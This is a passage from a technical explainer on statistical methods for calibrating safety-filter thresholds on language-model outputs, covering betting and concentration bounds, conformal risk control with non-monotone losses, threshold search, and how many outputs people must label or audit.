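The middle term is the margin for chance, which is small if the losses vary little. The last term accounts for estimating the variance from the same data. For example, if a fixed threshold releases one full violation among 50 outputs and δ = 0.1, the observed risk is 2% and the variance is 0.0196, so the middle term is 4.8 percentage points. The last term is 14.3 points, which brings the bound to 21.1%. Hoeffding's inequality with the same constants gives 19.3%, and the exact test gives 7.6%. The bound that adapts to the variance is therefore the loosest of the three here, entirely because of its last term. Even with no violations, it would require 71 labels to support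 a 10% target.

The **betting** method adds no such fixed amount. It models a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the true risk is below α.

1. Before seeing each labelled output, the gambler chooses a stake, κ.
2. After seeing that output's loss, r, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + κ(α − r). Wealth rises a little after a clean output and falls sharply after a serious violation.
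3. If the true risk is α or more, each multiplier has an expected value of at most 1, so the gambler has no way to make money on average. Ville's inequality, a standard result on fair and unfavourable games, then says that the chance of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ.
4. With δ = 0.1, the user accepts the threshold if wealth reaches 10.

If α is 0.1 and the gambler uses κ = 0.9 throughout, a clean output multiplies wealth by 1.09 and a full violation multiplies it by 0.19. After 49 clean outputs and one violation, the gambler has about 13 units, so the threshold passes. With two violations among the 50 outputs, the gambler has 2.3 units, so it fails. The exact test gives the same results. But if every violation has a severity of 0.5, each one multiplies wealth by 0.64, and a fixed threshold can release three of them and still pass, with about 15 units. With the same severities, conformal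 risk control allowed eight, but its guarantee holds only on average.

The highest stake that can't lead to debt is 1/(1 − α), or 1.11 for a 10% target. With that stake, 22 clean outputs are enough to bring the wealth to 10, exactly as in the binomial test, but a single full violation reduces it to zero. Kotte adjusts the stake as the data come in, makes no bet on the first output and never stakes more than 0.5. This is safer when violations are common, but it takes at least 49 clean outputs to pass a 10% target. The order of the outputs affects the final wealth when stakes vary, so Kotte repeats the game under 22 orderings chosen in advance and keeps the lowest result.

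### Kotte's comparison

Kotte tested the three bounds on language models that extract names from text, fill in structured records, answer factual questions or classify inputs. The tests used six open-weight models and eight datasets, with δ set to 0.1 throughout. They covered 716 configurations, each a combination of model, dataset, score and target. The target applied only to released outputs, so a filter could meet it by withholding more. A configuration counted as certified if the method found a threshold that passed.

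| | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, out of 716 (strict targets, up to 20%) | 51 | 72 | 80 |
| Certified when the losses varied little (88 configurations) | 47 | 65 | 72 |
| Certified when they varied more (628 configurations) | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Share certified with a tenth of the data for calibration | 1.1% | 1.9% | 4.2% |

The betting bound did best, and its relative advantage was largest when labels were scarce, but it certified only about one configuration in nine. In most of the others, the model's error rate was above the target, which no choice of bound can fix. Most of the certified configurations involved easy problems, such as filling in structured records, where the average loss was about 3%.

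For looser targets, the order changed. At a target of 30%, Hoeffding's inequality certified 42 of 179 configurations, betting 41 and Bernstein 35. At 40%, the figures were 57, 55 and 48. Kotte attributes Bernstein's fall in the ranking to its last term, which stays the same size however loose the target is, while the benefit of lower variance disappears as losses become more variable. The difference between betting and Hoeffding's inequality is too small to matter much at these targets.

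All three bounds were cautious. The guarantee allowed a 10% chance of failure, but pooled over five random splits of the data, only one certified threshold in 261 exceeded its target on test data with Hoeffding's inequality, one in 361 with Bernstein and one in 409 with betting. Some of this margin reflects the easy tasks, but some probably comes from unnecessary strictness that made the thresholds less useful. Kotte also mentions that the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, a tighter alternative to Hoeffding's inequality, failed in 6 of 479 cases. The three main bounds don't include the exact binomial test, even though half of the datasets had yes-or-no losses.

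The results also apply only partly to someone with 50 labels, because most of the calibration sets had hundreds or thousands of examples. Even a tenth of the data was about 40 examples for the smallest datasets and over 300 for the largest. The ranking of the bounds at strict targets is therefore more likely to hold for small sets than the percentages are.

The term in Kotte's title, "conformal risk control", has two meanings. Kotte uses it for tests that keep the risk at or below α except with probability δ. In the original paper by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, it means a method that bounds the average risk and has no δ. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, reserve the name for control of the expected loss and list high-probability methods separately. Readers can tell which meaning a paper uses by checking whether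 its guarantee includes a δ. In the running example, the same 50 labels and 10% target give a λ just under 0.70 under one meaning and just under 0.48 under the other.

### Getting more from the same labels

Splitting scarce labels between building the scorer and calibrating the threshold leaves few for each. A team that used 25 of its 50 labels to train a scorer would have 25 left for calibration. With a 10% target, conformal risk control would then allow the team to release at most one labelled violation, because one violation gives a bound of 2/26, or 7.7%, and two give 3/26, or 11.5%.

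Cross-validation uses every label for both training and calibration, so it needs no fixed split. King's College London's *Cross-Validation Conformal Risk Control* (2024) describes a method that divides the data into parts called folds and, for each fold, trains a model on all the others. To make a prediction, the method merges the prediction sets from all the models, using a threshold calibrated on the fold each model left out. The guarantee still concerns the average risk. In experiments on regression and on predicting the timing of future events, the method gave smaller prediction sets than a fixed split when data were limited.

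Cross-validation requires training and running several models, which is practical for a small classifier on top of a language model's outputs but hardly practical for the language model itself. It also doesn't help in the running example, where the scorer already exists and all 50 labels go to calibration.

The real next output is often less harmful than the worst case assumed in calibration, so Bai and Ramdas's method considers every possible next output in turn. For each one, it adds that output to the calibration set and calculates the total loss if each of the n + 1 members were treated as the unseen one. If the total is below the limit of (n + 1)α, the method divides the difference equally among the members and relaxes the threshold as far as those shares allow. The new threshold is never stricter than the original, and the bound on average risk still holds. The user can repeat the process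 to try to relax the threshold further.

They tested it with 50 calibration images and a classifier that could output one of 100 classes, a group of five classes, or all 100. With a target risk of 15%, ordinary conformal risk control had an average risk of 14.2% and left 10.8 possible classes per image. After 500 rounds, the risk was 14.95% and 8.9 classes were left per image. A single round achieved between 10% and 26% of the full gain, and 50 rounds achieved at least 95%.

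Replacing the constant B with a smaller limit on the loss, an idea that Bai and Ramdas credit to Yeh and colleagues, was simpler and made a bigger difference at very strict targets. With 50 labels and a target of 2%, the total allowed loss is 51 × 0.02, or 1.02, and the invented worst case takes up 1 of that. In one version of the experiment, the worst possible loss was known to be small whenever the predictions were vague. Using this smaller limit raised the average risk from 0.04% to 1.96% and made the predictions considerably more specific.

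Neither change helps when violations are yes-or-no. In the running example, the total allowed loss is 5.1 and the conformal threshold already uses 5. Releasing any further kind of violation would add at least 1 to the total for some possible next output, but only 0.1 is left. The improvement is therefore worth trying when labellers grade severity or the system can choose between several levels of caution, but not when the system simply releases or withholds.

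It also removes a safety margin that some users would prefer to keep. Raising the average risk from 14.2% to 14.95% leaves the marginal guarantee intact, but with only 50 labels it makes the chosen threshold more likely to have a true risk above 15%. Someone who needs a high-probability guarantee has to move the threshold the other way, toward lower risk.

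## When can the threshold be found by bisection search?

Conformal risk control and the exact binomial test both give a check that a threshold λ must pass, but the highest threshold that passes still has to be found. Because λ can take any value between 0 and 1, a natural method is **bisection**, which repeatedly halves the interval containing the answer.

### Halving the interval

1. Start with a lower end that passes the check and an upper end that fails it. For a filter, λ = 0 releases nothing and λ = 1 releases everything.
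2. Check the midpoint. This is one probe.
3. If the midpoint passes, make it the new lower end. If it fails, make it the new upper end.
4. Repeat until the interval is narrow enough, then return the lower end.

Each probe halves the interval containing λ, so seven probes shrink an interval of length 1 to 1/128, or about 0.008, which locates λ to within 0.01. Six probes would leave an interval of about 0.016. Stepping through the same range in hundredths could take 100 checks. A precision of 0.001 takes ten probes.

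Suppose the limit is 10% of all outputs and the search uses the check from conformal risk control, (k + 1)/51 ≤ 0.1, where k is the number of labelled violations released. The probes at 0.5, 0.625 and 0.6875 pass, and the one at 0.75 fails. After seven probes, the interval runs from 0.695 to 0.703. The lower end releases the same 37 acceptable outputs and four violations as the conformal threshold, just under 0.70. Stopping slightly short of the exact threshold is safe because a lower λ can't increase a monotone loss. The search shouldn't return the upper end, which releases a fifth violation and fails the check.

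Bisection works here because k never falls as λ rises, so the check switches from pass to fail only once. The guarantee comes entirely from the check and exchangeability. Bisecting on the raw rate, k/50 ≤ 0.1, would be just as quick but give a λ just under 0.74, which is too high for the guarantee to hold.

With ten violations, sorting their scores and taking the fifth gives the exact threshold, so no search is needed. Bisection is worth using when each check is slow, for example when a graded loss has to be recomputed on thousands of images.

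### One set of labels, two answers

Suppose the user wants violations to make up at most 10% of released outputs, and for now checks only the rate on the labelled set. This rate rises with each additional violation released and falls with each additional acceptable output, so it can cross the limit more than once.

| λ | Outputs released | Violations among them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| just under 0.62 | 38 | 3 | 7.9% |
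| 0.62 | 39 | 4 | 10.3% |
| 0.64 | 40 | 4 | 10.0% |
| just under 0.70 | 41 | 4 | 9.8% |
| 0.70 | 42 | 5 | 11.9% |

Every threshold below 0.62 passes, and so does every threshold from 0.64 to just under 0.70, but those from 0.62 to just under 0.64 fail. The next table shows bisection from two starting intervals, each with a lower end that passes and an upper end that fails.

| Probe | Starting on [0, 1] | Starting on [0, 0.9] |
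|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, pass | 0.450, pass |
| 2 | 0.750, fail | 0.675, pass |
| 3 | 0.625, fail | 0.788, fail |
| 4 | 0.563, pass | 0.731, fail |
| 5 | 0.594, pass | 0.703, fail |
| 6 | 0.609, pass | 0.689, pass |
| 7 | 0.617, pass | 0.696, pass |
| Final interval | 0.617 to 0.625 | 0.696 to 0.703 |

In the first run, the third probe landed in the gap, and the search discarded everything above it, including the upper passing stretch. In the second run, the second probe landed in that stretch, and the search discarded everything below the probe. Bisection only ensures that the lower end of its interval passes and the upper end fails, so it finds some crossing of the limit. Here the starting interval determined which one, although it has nothing to do with how safe the outputs are.

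Running several searches and keeping the highest threshold favours thresholds that did well by luck. Zhou and Wang measured this selection effect in their simulated detector.

### How much a non-monotone loss can cost

Conformal risk control has the same weakness when the loss is not monotone. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, the largest possible loss, whatever target the user sets. Their example has many unsafe settings, whose losses vary independently of one another, and one safe setting that the method can fall back on.

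With 50 labelled examples and a target risk of 10%, a setting passes if it produces at most four violations. A setting whose true risk is 20% has a 1.85% chance of passing by luck. With ten such settings, the method picks one of them 17% of the time, and the expected risk is 3.4%. With 100, it picks one 85% of the time, and the expected risk is 16.9%. The expected risk exceeds the target once there are 38 or more. This example assumes that settings pass or fail independently. Real thresholds don't, because neighbouring ones release mostly the same outputs, but the example shows why a finer grid can increase the risk.

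Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, bound the damage for any loss between 0 and B. If the user picks from m settings with n independent labels, and the strictest setting has a true risk of at most α, then the expected loss is at most α + D, where

D = B√(ln(2m) / 2n) + B / (2√(2n ln(2m))).

For 100 settings and B = 1, D is 1.8 percentage points with 10,000 labels and 5.6 points with 1,000. With 50 labels, it is 25 points, or 16 points if there are only two settings. The user can get back to α by running the method at a target of α − D, unless D is larger than α. Aldirawi and colleagues construct cases where the excess grows at this rate, so a better proof couldn't remove the problem for all losses.

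Aldirawi and colleagues tried the correction on a detector that marks objects in photographs, with a loss that penalised both missed objects and overlong lists of detections. They used 2,500 calibration images and a target loss of 33%. Ordinary conformal risk control had an average loss close to the target but exceeded it in about 48% of random splits, which is allowed because its guarantee covers only the average. The corrected method exceeded the target in about 1% of splits and returned 8.7 detections per image instead of 5.1. The formal guarantee also requires the strictest setting to have a true risk of at most the reduced target, about 29%. The observed risk at that setting was about 32%, and Aldirawi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established this condition.

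### Scanning from the safe end

The simplest way to make the answer independent of the starting interval is to start from the strictest threshold, raise λ in small steps and stop at the first failure. In the running example, the scan stops at 0.62. It doesn't reach the higher range of passing thresholds, which depended on two acceptable outputs scoring 0.64 and 0.66.

A scan that checks only the raw rate still has no guarantee. With **Learn Then Test**, the user lists the candidate thresholds in advance and tests each as a hypothesis, for example with the exact binomial test. The chosen threshold then has a high-probability guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) uses this method as the standard baseline for losses that aren't monotone.

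Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one that should fail passes by luck. Dividing δ by the number of candidates corrects for this, but with 100 candidates and α = δ = 0.1, it raises the number of clean labels a threshold needs to pass from 22 to 66. **Fixed-sequence testing** avoids this increase. It tests the candidates in an order chosen in advance, uses the full δ each time, stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed.

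No correction is needed because the procedure can accept an unsafe threshold only if it accepts the first candidate in the list whose true risk is above α. A valid test accepts that candidate with probability at most δ. The candidate's place in the list depends on the true risks and not on the labels, so this bound holds however many candidates come after it. The argument doesn't require risk to rise steadily with λ.

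The argument does not generally hold for bisection, because bisection skips thresholds. The second run above went from 0.45 straight to 0.675, so it could have accepted an unsafe threshold without testing the first unsafe one. But if the test can switch from pass to fail only once along the list, bisection gives the same answer as the full scan, so the same guarantee holds. This is the case when the limit is on released violations as a share of all outputs, where the exact test allows one labelled violation and the scan ends just under 0.48.

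When violations are measured as a share of released outputs, the exact test's sample size is the number of released outputs. With α = δ = 0.1, a threshold passes with no violations if it releases at least 22 outputs, with one if it releases at least 38 and with two if it releases at least 52. In the running example, a threshold can release at most 20 outputs with no violations, 28 with one and 34 with two. Thresholds that release more violations also fail, so the filter has to withhold everything. The threshold just under 0.62 fails even though its violation rate is 7.9%, because a filter with a true rate of 10% would do at least as well 46% of the time.

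A fixed sequence can also stop too early. Suppose the limit is a 15% violation rate. Just under a threshold of 0.35, the filter releases 20 outputs with no violations and passes. At 0.35 it releases 21 outputs with one violation. If the true violation rate were 15%, a result at least this good would occur 15.5% of the time, so the threshold fails. Just under 0.48, the filter releases 28 outputs, still with one violation, and that probability falls to 6.3%, which would pass. A sequence that includes 0.35 stops there, but a coarser one could skip it. The user must choose the spacing before seeing the labels, because a spacing chosen afterwards could let a threshold pass by luck.

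A scan can also end immediately if it starts at a very strict threshold, which may release only three or four outputs, too few to pass any test. Scoring doesn't require labels, so the user can score a separate batch of unlabelled outputs to find a starting threshold that should release at least 22 of 50.

### Making the loss monotone

Another remedy is to replace each output's loss at λ with its highest loss at λ or any stricter threshold. This replacement loss never decreases as λ increases, so ordinary conformal risk control applies. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee also holds for the original loss, because the original is never larger than the replacement. They warn that the method is powerful only when the original loss is nearly monotone.

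The share of released outputs that are violations is far from that. To apply conformal risk control, the user first has to turn this ratio into an average of individual losses. Angelopoulos does this for a classifier that may abstain. Applied to the filter, the same method assigns a loss of 1 to a released violation, 0 to a released acceptable output, and α to a withheld output. The average loss is at most α exactly when violations make up at most a fraction α of the released outputs.

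An acceptable output's loss falls from α to 0 when λ reaches its score. Making the loss monotone removes that fall, so every acceptable output keeps a loss of α at every λ. The average over the labelled outputs therefore cannot drop below α. Adding the invented worst case raises it above α, so the method withholds every output, however many labels there are.

The user could instead take the highest average loss over all stricter thresholds, which is much less severe because rises and falls in the losses on individual examples cancel out in the average. This is the same as scanning from the safe end. Aldirawi and colleagues point out that the earlier guarantee for this method was only asymptotic, meaning it held in the limit of a large calibration set.

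### Stability in place of monotonicity

Two papers from 2026 give finite-sample guarantees based on how much the chosen setting depends on any one label. Angelopoulos compares the real method, which uses n labels, with a reference method that also uses the new case's label. His theorem has three conditions.

1. The n + 1 cases are exchangeable, and the order of the labels doesn't affect either method.
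2. The reference method has an expected loss of at most α − β.
3. If each of the n + 1 cases is left out in turn and the real method chooses a setting without it, the expected average loss on the left-out cases is at most β higher than the reference method's.

The real method's expected loss on the new case is then at most α. The proof is short because exchangeability makes the new case equally likely to be any of those left out. For a monotone loss, conformal risk control satisfies the third condition with β = 0, so the usual guarantee is a special case of this one.

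For other losses, β must be found another way. One of Angelopoulos's results covers losses that change smoothly with the setting. It requires the average loss to cross α at a clearly nonzero slope and to stay away from α on the looser side of that crossing. The excess is then proportional to 1/(n + 1). This condition excludes cases like the running example, whose average loss touches the limit near both 0.62 and 0.70. If a labeller changed the output at 0.64 from acceptable to a violation, the highest passing threshold would drop from just under 0.70 to just under 0.62.

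For violations among released outputs, Angelopoulos proves that β is at most

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when one case is left out. He shows that K tends to be small when the score ranks well, because the running error rate then spends little time near α. In the running example, leaving out any one of the four released violations moves the highest passing threshold from just under 0.70 to just under 0.74, or two places. If two were typical, β would be as much as 7.1 percentage points.

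The final bound is even looser. Angelopoulos states that the error rate among released outputs is at most α + β, but a bound of α + β on the average loss only limits that rate to α + β/p, where p is the share of outputs released. With 82% of outputs released, the limit in the running example would be 18.6%, only slightly below the 20% from releasing everything.

With more labels, the correction can be tiny. Angelopoulos estimates β by bootstrap, drawing new datasets with replacement from the labelled one, leaving out each case in turn and averaging the increase in loss. For an image classifier with 1,000 labels and a target accuracy of 90% on the images it chose to classify, the estimate was 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn Then Test was much more cautious. For a model that marks polyps in 500 medical images,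 with a limit on the share of marked pixels that were wrong, the estimate was 0.007 percentage points. Angelopoulos notes that the bootstrap estimate has no proven guarantee, and with 50 labels it would be based on much less data.

### Generalised conformal risk control

Prinster and colleagues change the search as well as the analysis. **Generalised conformal risk control** keeps the original check, with its invented worst case, but scans from the safe end and takes the loosest setting that passes along with every stricter one. For a monotone loss, this gives the same threshold as the original method. For other losses, their theorem assumes that the losses are exchangeable, never exceed B and are all at most α at the safest setting. It also assumes that a change of size d in λ changes any loss by at most Kd (this K is a constant, unrelated to the ranking), and that replacing one calibration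 case moves the chosen λ by at most ε on average. Then

expected loss on a new case ≤ α + Kε.

Scanning from the safe end isn't enough without the last two assumptions. Prinster and colleagues give a counterexample with two calibration cases, one new case, and B = 1.5α. The table lists the three cases' losses at each setting, from loosest to safest.

| Setting | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Average |
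|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 1.5α | 0.75α | 0.75α | α |
| Second | 0.75α | 1.5α | 0 | 0.75α |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1.5α | 0.5α |
| Safest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any single setting chosen in advance would keep the average loss within α. But if case 1 is the new one, the method uses the other two to pick the loosest setting, where case 1 has a loss of 1.5α. It picks the second setting if case 2 is new and the third if case 3 is new. The new case always has the highest possible loss, so the expected loss is 50% over the target.

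The smoothness assumption also rules out an ordinary filter, because an output's loss jumps when λ passes its score. With the rewritten loss for violations among released outputs, the scan fails at its first step for any number of labels. Withholding everything gives an average loss of exactly α, so adding the invented worst case puts even the safest setting over the limit.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5-Turbo's long answers to medical questions. GPT-4o had split the answers into individual claims, and each claim had a label for whether it agreed with a reference answer. The system removed claims whose confidence score was below a cut-off. An answer's loss was the share of its remaining claims that were false. This loss can rise when a stricter cut-off removes a true claim. They also measured recall, the share of true claims that were kept.

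Over 25 random splits of the data, generalised conformal risk control kept the average share of false claims at or below every target tested. Its recall was at least as high as that of the two alternatives, Learn Then Test and conformal risk control on losses made monotone, and often much higher. Part of the difference from Learn Then Test arises because that method gives a stronger, high-probability guarantee. Without smoothing, the share of false claims jumps as the cut-off passes each claim's score, so the experiment is better evidence that the method works on this kind of data than that the theorem's conditions held.

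### When every probe needs new outputs

All these searches reuse one set of labels, because a filter's threshold doesn't change the outputs. Changing a setting inside the generator, such as how far a retrained model may depart from a safe one, does change them, so labels collected at one setting may be for outputs that the generator might not produce at another. Each probe therefore needs new outputs and labels, and a seven-probe search with 50 labels per probe takes 350 labels. If only 50 labels are available in total, each probe gets seven. A setting with a true risk of 10% produces seven clean outputs 48% of the time.

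The result of each probe is now also noisy. If a setting passes when at most five of 50 outputs (10%) are violations, a setting with a true risk of 8% fails 21% of the time, and one with a true risk of 12% passes 44% of the time. Ordinary bisection can't recover from a wrong result because it discards half of the remaining interval after every probe.

For example, suppose that settings run from 0 (safest) to 1 (loosest), and that the true risk rises in a straight line from 0% to 30% across that range. The loosest setting that meets a 10% limit is about 0.33. The first probe, at 0.5, has a true risk of 15% but a 22% chance of passing. If it passes, the search can only return settings of 0.5 or above, which all have a risk of at least 15%, however accurate the later probes are.

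Even if the early probes are judged correctly, the later ones are harder to judge because they approach the point where the true risk equals the limit. With 50 labels and a risk of 10%, the observed rate has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points. Reducing that to one point takes 900 labels. In this example, the last two probes of an error-free search would have true risks within 0.2 points of the limit, so 50 labels would give the correct answer only slightly more often than chance. The seven-probe calculation accounts for the numerical precision of the search but not for this sampling error.

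**Noisy bisection** allows for wrong answers by never discarding any part of the interval. One version, probabilistic bisection, starts by giving equal probability to every possible location of the crossing and probes at the median. If probes are right 80% of the time and the one at 0.5 passes, the probability that the crossing lies above 0.5 rises from 50% to 80%. The next probe goes to the new median, 0.69, whereas ordinary bisection would probe at 0.75. If later probes keep failing, the median moves back below 0.5, so the search can recover if the first result was wrong.

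This method makes better use of the labels but still assumes a single crossing. It also requires a value for how often probes are right, and they are right less often near the crossing. It estimates where the limit lies but does not guarantee that the risk there is at most α.

Bisection has a further drawback if probes can do harm, because its first probe is at the middle of the range, which may be far beyond what is safe. Prinster and colleagues point out that collecting data from an unsafe model may be unacceptable in serious applications. Their conformal policy control instead estimates the risk of looser settings by reweighting outputs from the safe model. Scanning from the safe end also limits exposure to unsafe settings, although each step needs its own labels.

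### Checking the final setting on new labels

After a search, estimating the chosen setting's risk from the same labels used to choose it brings back the selection effect, which Prinster and colleagues discuss as the "optimizer's curse". When a setting with a true risk of 12% passes the five-in-50 check, its observed rate averages only 7.8%.

Using the results to decide when to stop labelling causes a similar error. Suppose a user applies the exact test with α = δ = 0.1 after 22 labels, and repeats it after 38 and then 52 if the setting hasn't yet passed. A setting with a true risk of exactly 10% should pass at most 10% of the time, but with three attempts it passes 17% of the time. The betting method avoids this problem for a fixed setting because its bound limits the chance of ever reaching the required wealth.

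The cleanest solution is to finish the search, fix the setting, and then generate and label new outputs at that setting for a single test. Because the new labels played no part in choosing the setting, the test is valid even if the search was noisy, assumed the wrong shape or involved guesswork. With 50 new labels, the exact test allows one violation.

The search should therefore aim for a risk well below the limit. With 50 new labels, a setting whose true risk is 8% passes the final test 8% of the time, one at 5% passes 28% of the time, and one at 2% passes 74% of the time. Someone with few labels may do better to compare two or three cautious settings roughly and save most of the labels for the final test.

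If the setting fails, testing a stricter one creates another chance for a bad setting to pass by luck. A user who wants up to three attempts can divide δ by three, which raises the minimum number of clean labels per attempt from 22 to 33. Alternatively, the user can use the search only to choose a short list of settings, then test them from strictest to loosest with new labels for each, stopping at the first failure. This is fixed-sequence testing again, so each test can use the full δ.

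## What does manual inspection contribute, and how many outputs must people read?

Every calibration method described so far assumes that the outputs are already labelled, but someone has to read them to label them. People also read outputs for other reasons, and the reason determines which outputs they should pick and whether they can reuse them.

| Job | Outputs to read | Reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the criterion for a violation | Varied and awkward cases, picked by hand | Can share outputs with exploration |
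| Exploring, to choose a score and a range of thresholds | Any that seem informative | Can share outputs with criterion-writing |
| Labelling the calibration set | A random draw from everything the generator produces | New outputs only |
| Auditing after release | A random draw from the released outputs | New outputs only |

The first two jobs can share outputs because neither produces a guarantee. A team can read the same hundred drafts to agree on what counts as a violation, compare two scorers and work out roughly where useful thresholds lie. Labellers then apply the finished criterion to outputs that nobody has read, preferably without seeing the scores, which could sway them. If they change the criterion halfway through, they have to relabel the earlier outputs.

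Exploration must not use the calibration set, because whatever looks best there probably does so partly by luck. Suppose a team wants to miss at most 10% of violations and tries five scorers on the same ten labelled violations. The scorers are equally good and have the same spread of scores, but their mistakes are unrelated. For any one scorer, setting λ just below the lowest of the ten scores misses 9.1% of new violations on average. If the team calibrates all five this way and keeps the one with the highest λ, the average miss rate is 19.9%. Real scorers tend to make similar mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

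Informal reuse counts too, such as looking over a model judge's disagreements with human labellers and then tweaking its prompt. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compares this to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result.

An audit checks a threshold that is already in use. In *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recommend that banks periodically sample outputs for human review and adjust their thresholds if necessary. After an adjustment, the next audit needs a fresh sample. It is also worth reading some withheld outputs, because the released ones don't show how many acceptable outputs the filter withholds.

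### What a clean inspection establishes

If someone reads 30 randomly drawn released outputs and finds no violations, the exact binomial test gives a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the violation rate. At that rate, a random sample of 30 would have a 5% chance of containing no violations. For n outputs with no violations, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

The next table gives the number of outputs to read for a 95% upper bound at or below a given limit.

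| Limit on violations among released outputs | If none are violations | If one is | If two are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

As with the earlier exact tests, the team has to choose the sample size before it starts reading.

Reading thirty outputs picked by eye near the threshold gives no such bound, even though they may look like the riskiest. In the running example with λ just under 0.70, the two released outputs nearest the threshold score 0.64 and 0.66, and both are acceptable. All four released violations score 0.62 or lower, so someone who read only the borderline cases could miss them all.

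*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) works out what labels establish without any assumption about how the labelled outputs were chosen. If a filter has released 1,000 outputs and a person has read 30 and found no violations, the other 970 could all be acceptable or all be violations, so the violation rate among the 1,000 could be anything from 0% to 97%. Random selection makes the high rates implausible. Reading hand-picked outputs can prove that a kind of violation occurs, and often suggests why, but it can't prove that violations are rare.

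Someone who wants to concentrate on high-scoring outputs can use **stratified sampling**, which means dividing the outputs into score bands, sampling at random within each band and weighting each band's result by its size. Suppose 900 released outputs score below 0.5 and 100 score above it. A reader samples 15 from each band and finds three violations, all in the upper band. The estimated overall rate is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2%, whereas the unweighted rate would be 3 in 30, or 10%. The estimate is still imprecise, because 15 clean outputs only show that the rate in the lower band is below 18%.

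Choi and colleagues tested this on 8,000 multiple-choice answers from GPT-5.5, 80.5% of which were right, grouped into bands by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels split equally among the bands, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points, worse than the roughly 2.8 points that a simple random sample of 200 would give. Giving larger bands proportionally more labels reduced the error to 2.5 points, a saving of only about a fifth of the labels that a simple random sample would need for the same error.

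### When the labellers are wrong

All of these bounds assume the labels are correct. If labellers miss one violation in five regardless of its score, and never flag an acceptable output, the measured violation rate is 80% of the true one, however many outputs they label. A measured rate of 10% then means a true rate of 12.5%, and the 9.5% bound from 30 clean outputs becomes 11.9%.

Labellers can also flag acceptable outputs by mistake. Choi and colleagues give a formula for human error in measured accuracy, which for violations becomes

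measured rate = (1 − m) × true rate + f × (1 − true rate),

where m is the share of violations that labellers miss and f is the share of acceptable outputs that they wrongly flag. With m at 20% and f at 5%, a measured 10% is a true 6.7%. False alarms matter most when violations are rare. If the true rate is 1%, an f of 2% is enough to raise the measured rate to 2.8%.

If m and f are known, the team can solve the formula for the true rate, but the result is less precise. With m at 20% and no false alarms, the team needs about 56% more labels to reach the same precision. If nobody knows how reliable the labellers are, one label per output isn't enough to recover the true rate. Choi and colleagues suggest getting several labels for the same output, or having an expert settle disagreements.

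A limit on the share of violations missed is less sensitive to random oversights. If labellers overlook violations regardless of score, the ones they find are a smaller but still fair sample of all violations, so the rank argument holds. In the running example, overlooking two of the ten violations would leave eight, one fewer than the minimum for a 10% target.

Oversights that depend on the score are more dangerous. A subtle violation may both score low and escape the labeller, and low-scoring violations determine the threshold. Suppose the labellers always overlook the lowest-scoring of the ten violations. They label nine, set λ just under 0.48 and believe that the average miss rate is 1/10, when it is actually 2/11, or 18%.

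Having two people label the same outputs independently gives some idea of how large these errors are, but the percentage on which they agree can make the labels look more reliable than they are. Suppose each person flags ten of the 50 outputs, with six in common. They agree on 42 outputs, or 84%, yet each passed four that the other flagged. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each flagged 20% of outputs at random would agree 68% of the time, so kappa is (84 − 68)/(100 − 68), or 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. Arawjo advises against mixing human and model labels unless people reach "substantial agreement" with each other, which conventionally means a kappa of at least 0.61. Even perfect agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two people can overlook the same violation.

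### Stopping at the first acceptable sample

Some systems sample several answers to each prompt and aim to include at least one that is acceptable. Calibrating such a system can require judging every sample for every prompt. *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2024) introduces SCOPE-Gen, a method that needs far fewer judgements.

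1. For each calibration prompt, the generator produces samples one at a time and a person checks each one.
2. The person stops at the first acceptable sample. The method records a score for how far sampling had to go, which can be the number of samples or a total that also reflects their estimated quality.
3. Conformal prediction sets a threshold on this score. For a new prompt, the system keeps sampling until the score passes the threshold.

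The later samples don't need checking because a set that contains an acceptable answer still contains it after more samples are added. The same shortcut works in two more stages, which remove near-duplicates and low-quality samples. Each stage has its own threshold and part of the calibration data. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at the three stages, so a 70% target could mean about 89% at each.

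Kladny and colleagues compared SCOPE-Gen with conformal language modeling, an earlier method that checks a fixed number of samples per prompt. They used 600 calibration cases and allowed a 30% chance that the final set contains no acceptable answer.

| Task | Checks per case, earlier method | Checks per case, SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 20.0 | 4.2 |
| News summaries | 20.0 | 3.5 |
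| Trivia questions | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| Extending molecules | 19.3 | 8.6 |

For the radiology reports, this cuts the total from 12,000 checks to about 2,500. The checks were automated, so the experiment measured how many checks the method needs but not how much time a radiologist would save. The method also needs a generator that produces acceptable answers reasonably often. The method couldn't find a valid threshold in 20% of the radiology trials, compared with 24% for the earlier method.

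Splitting the calibration data three ways is difficult when there are few prompts. If a 10% failure target is divided equally among the three stages, each stage can fail only about 3.5% of the time, which requires at least 28 prompts per stage, or 84 in all. SCOPE-Gen may therefore require more prompts, although people read fewer outputs for each one.

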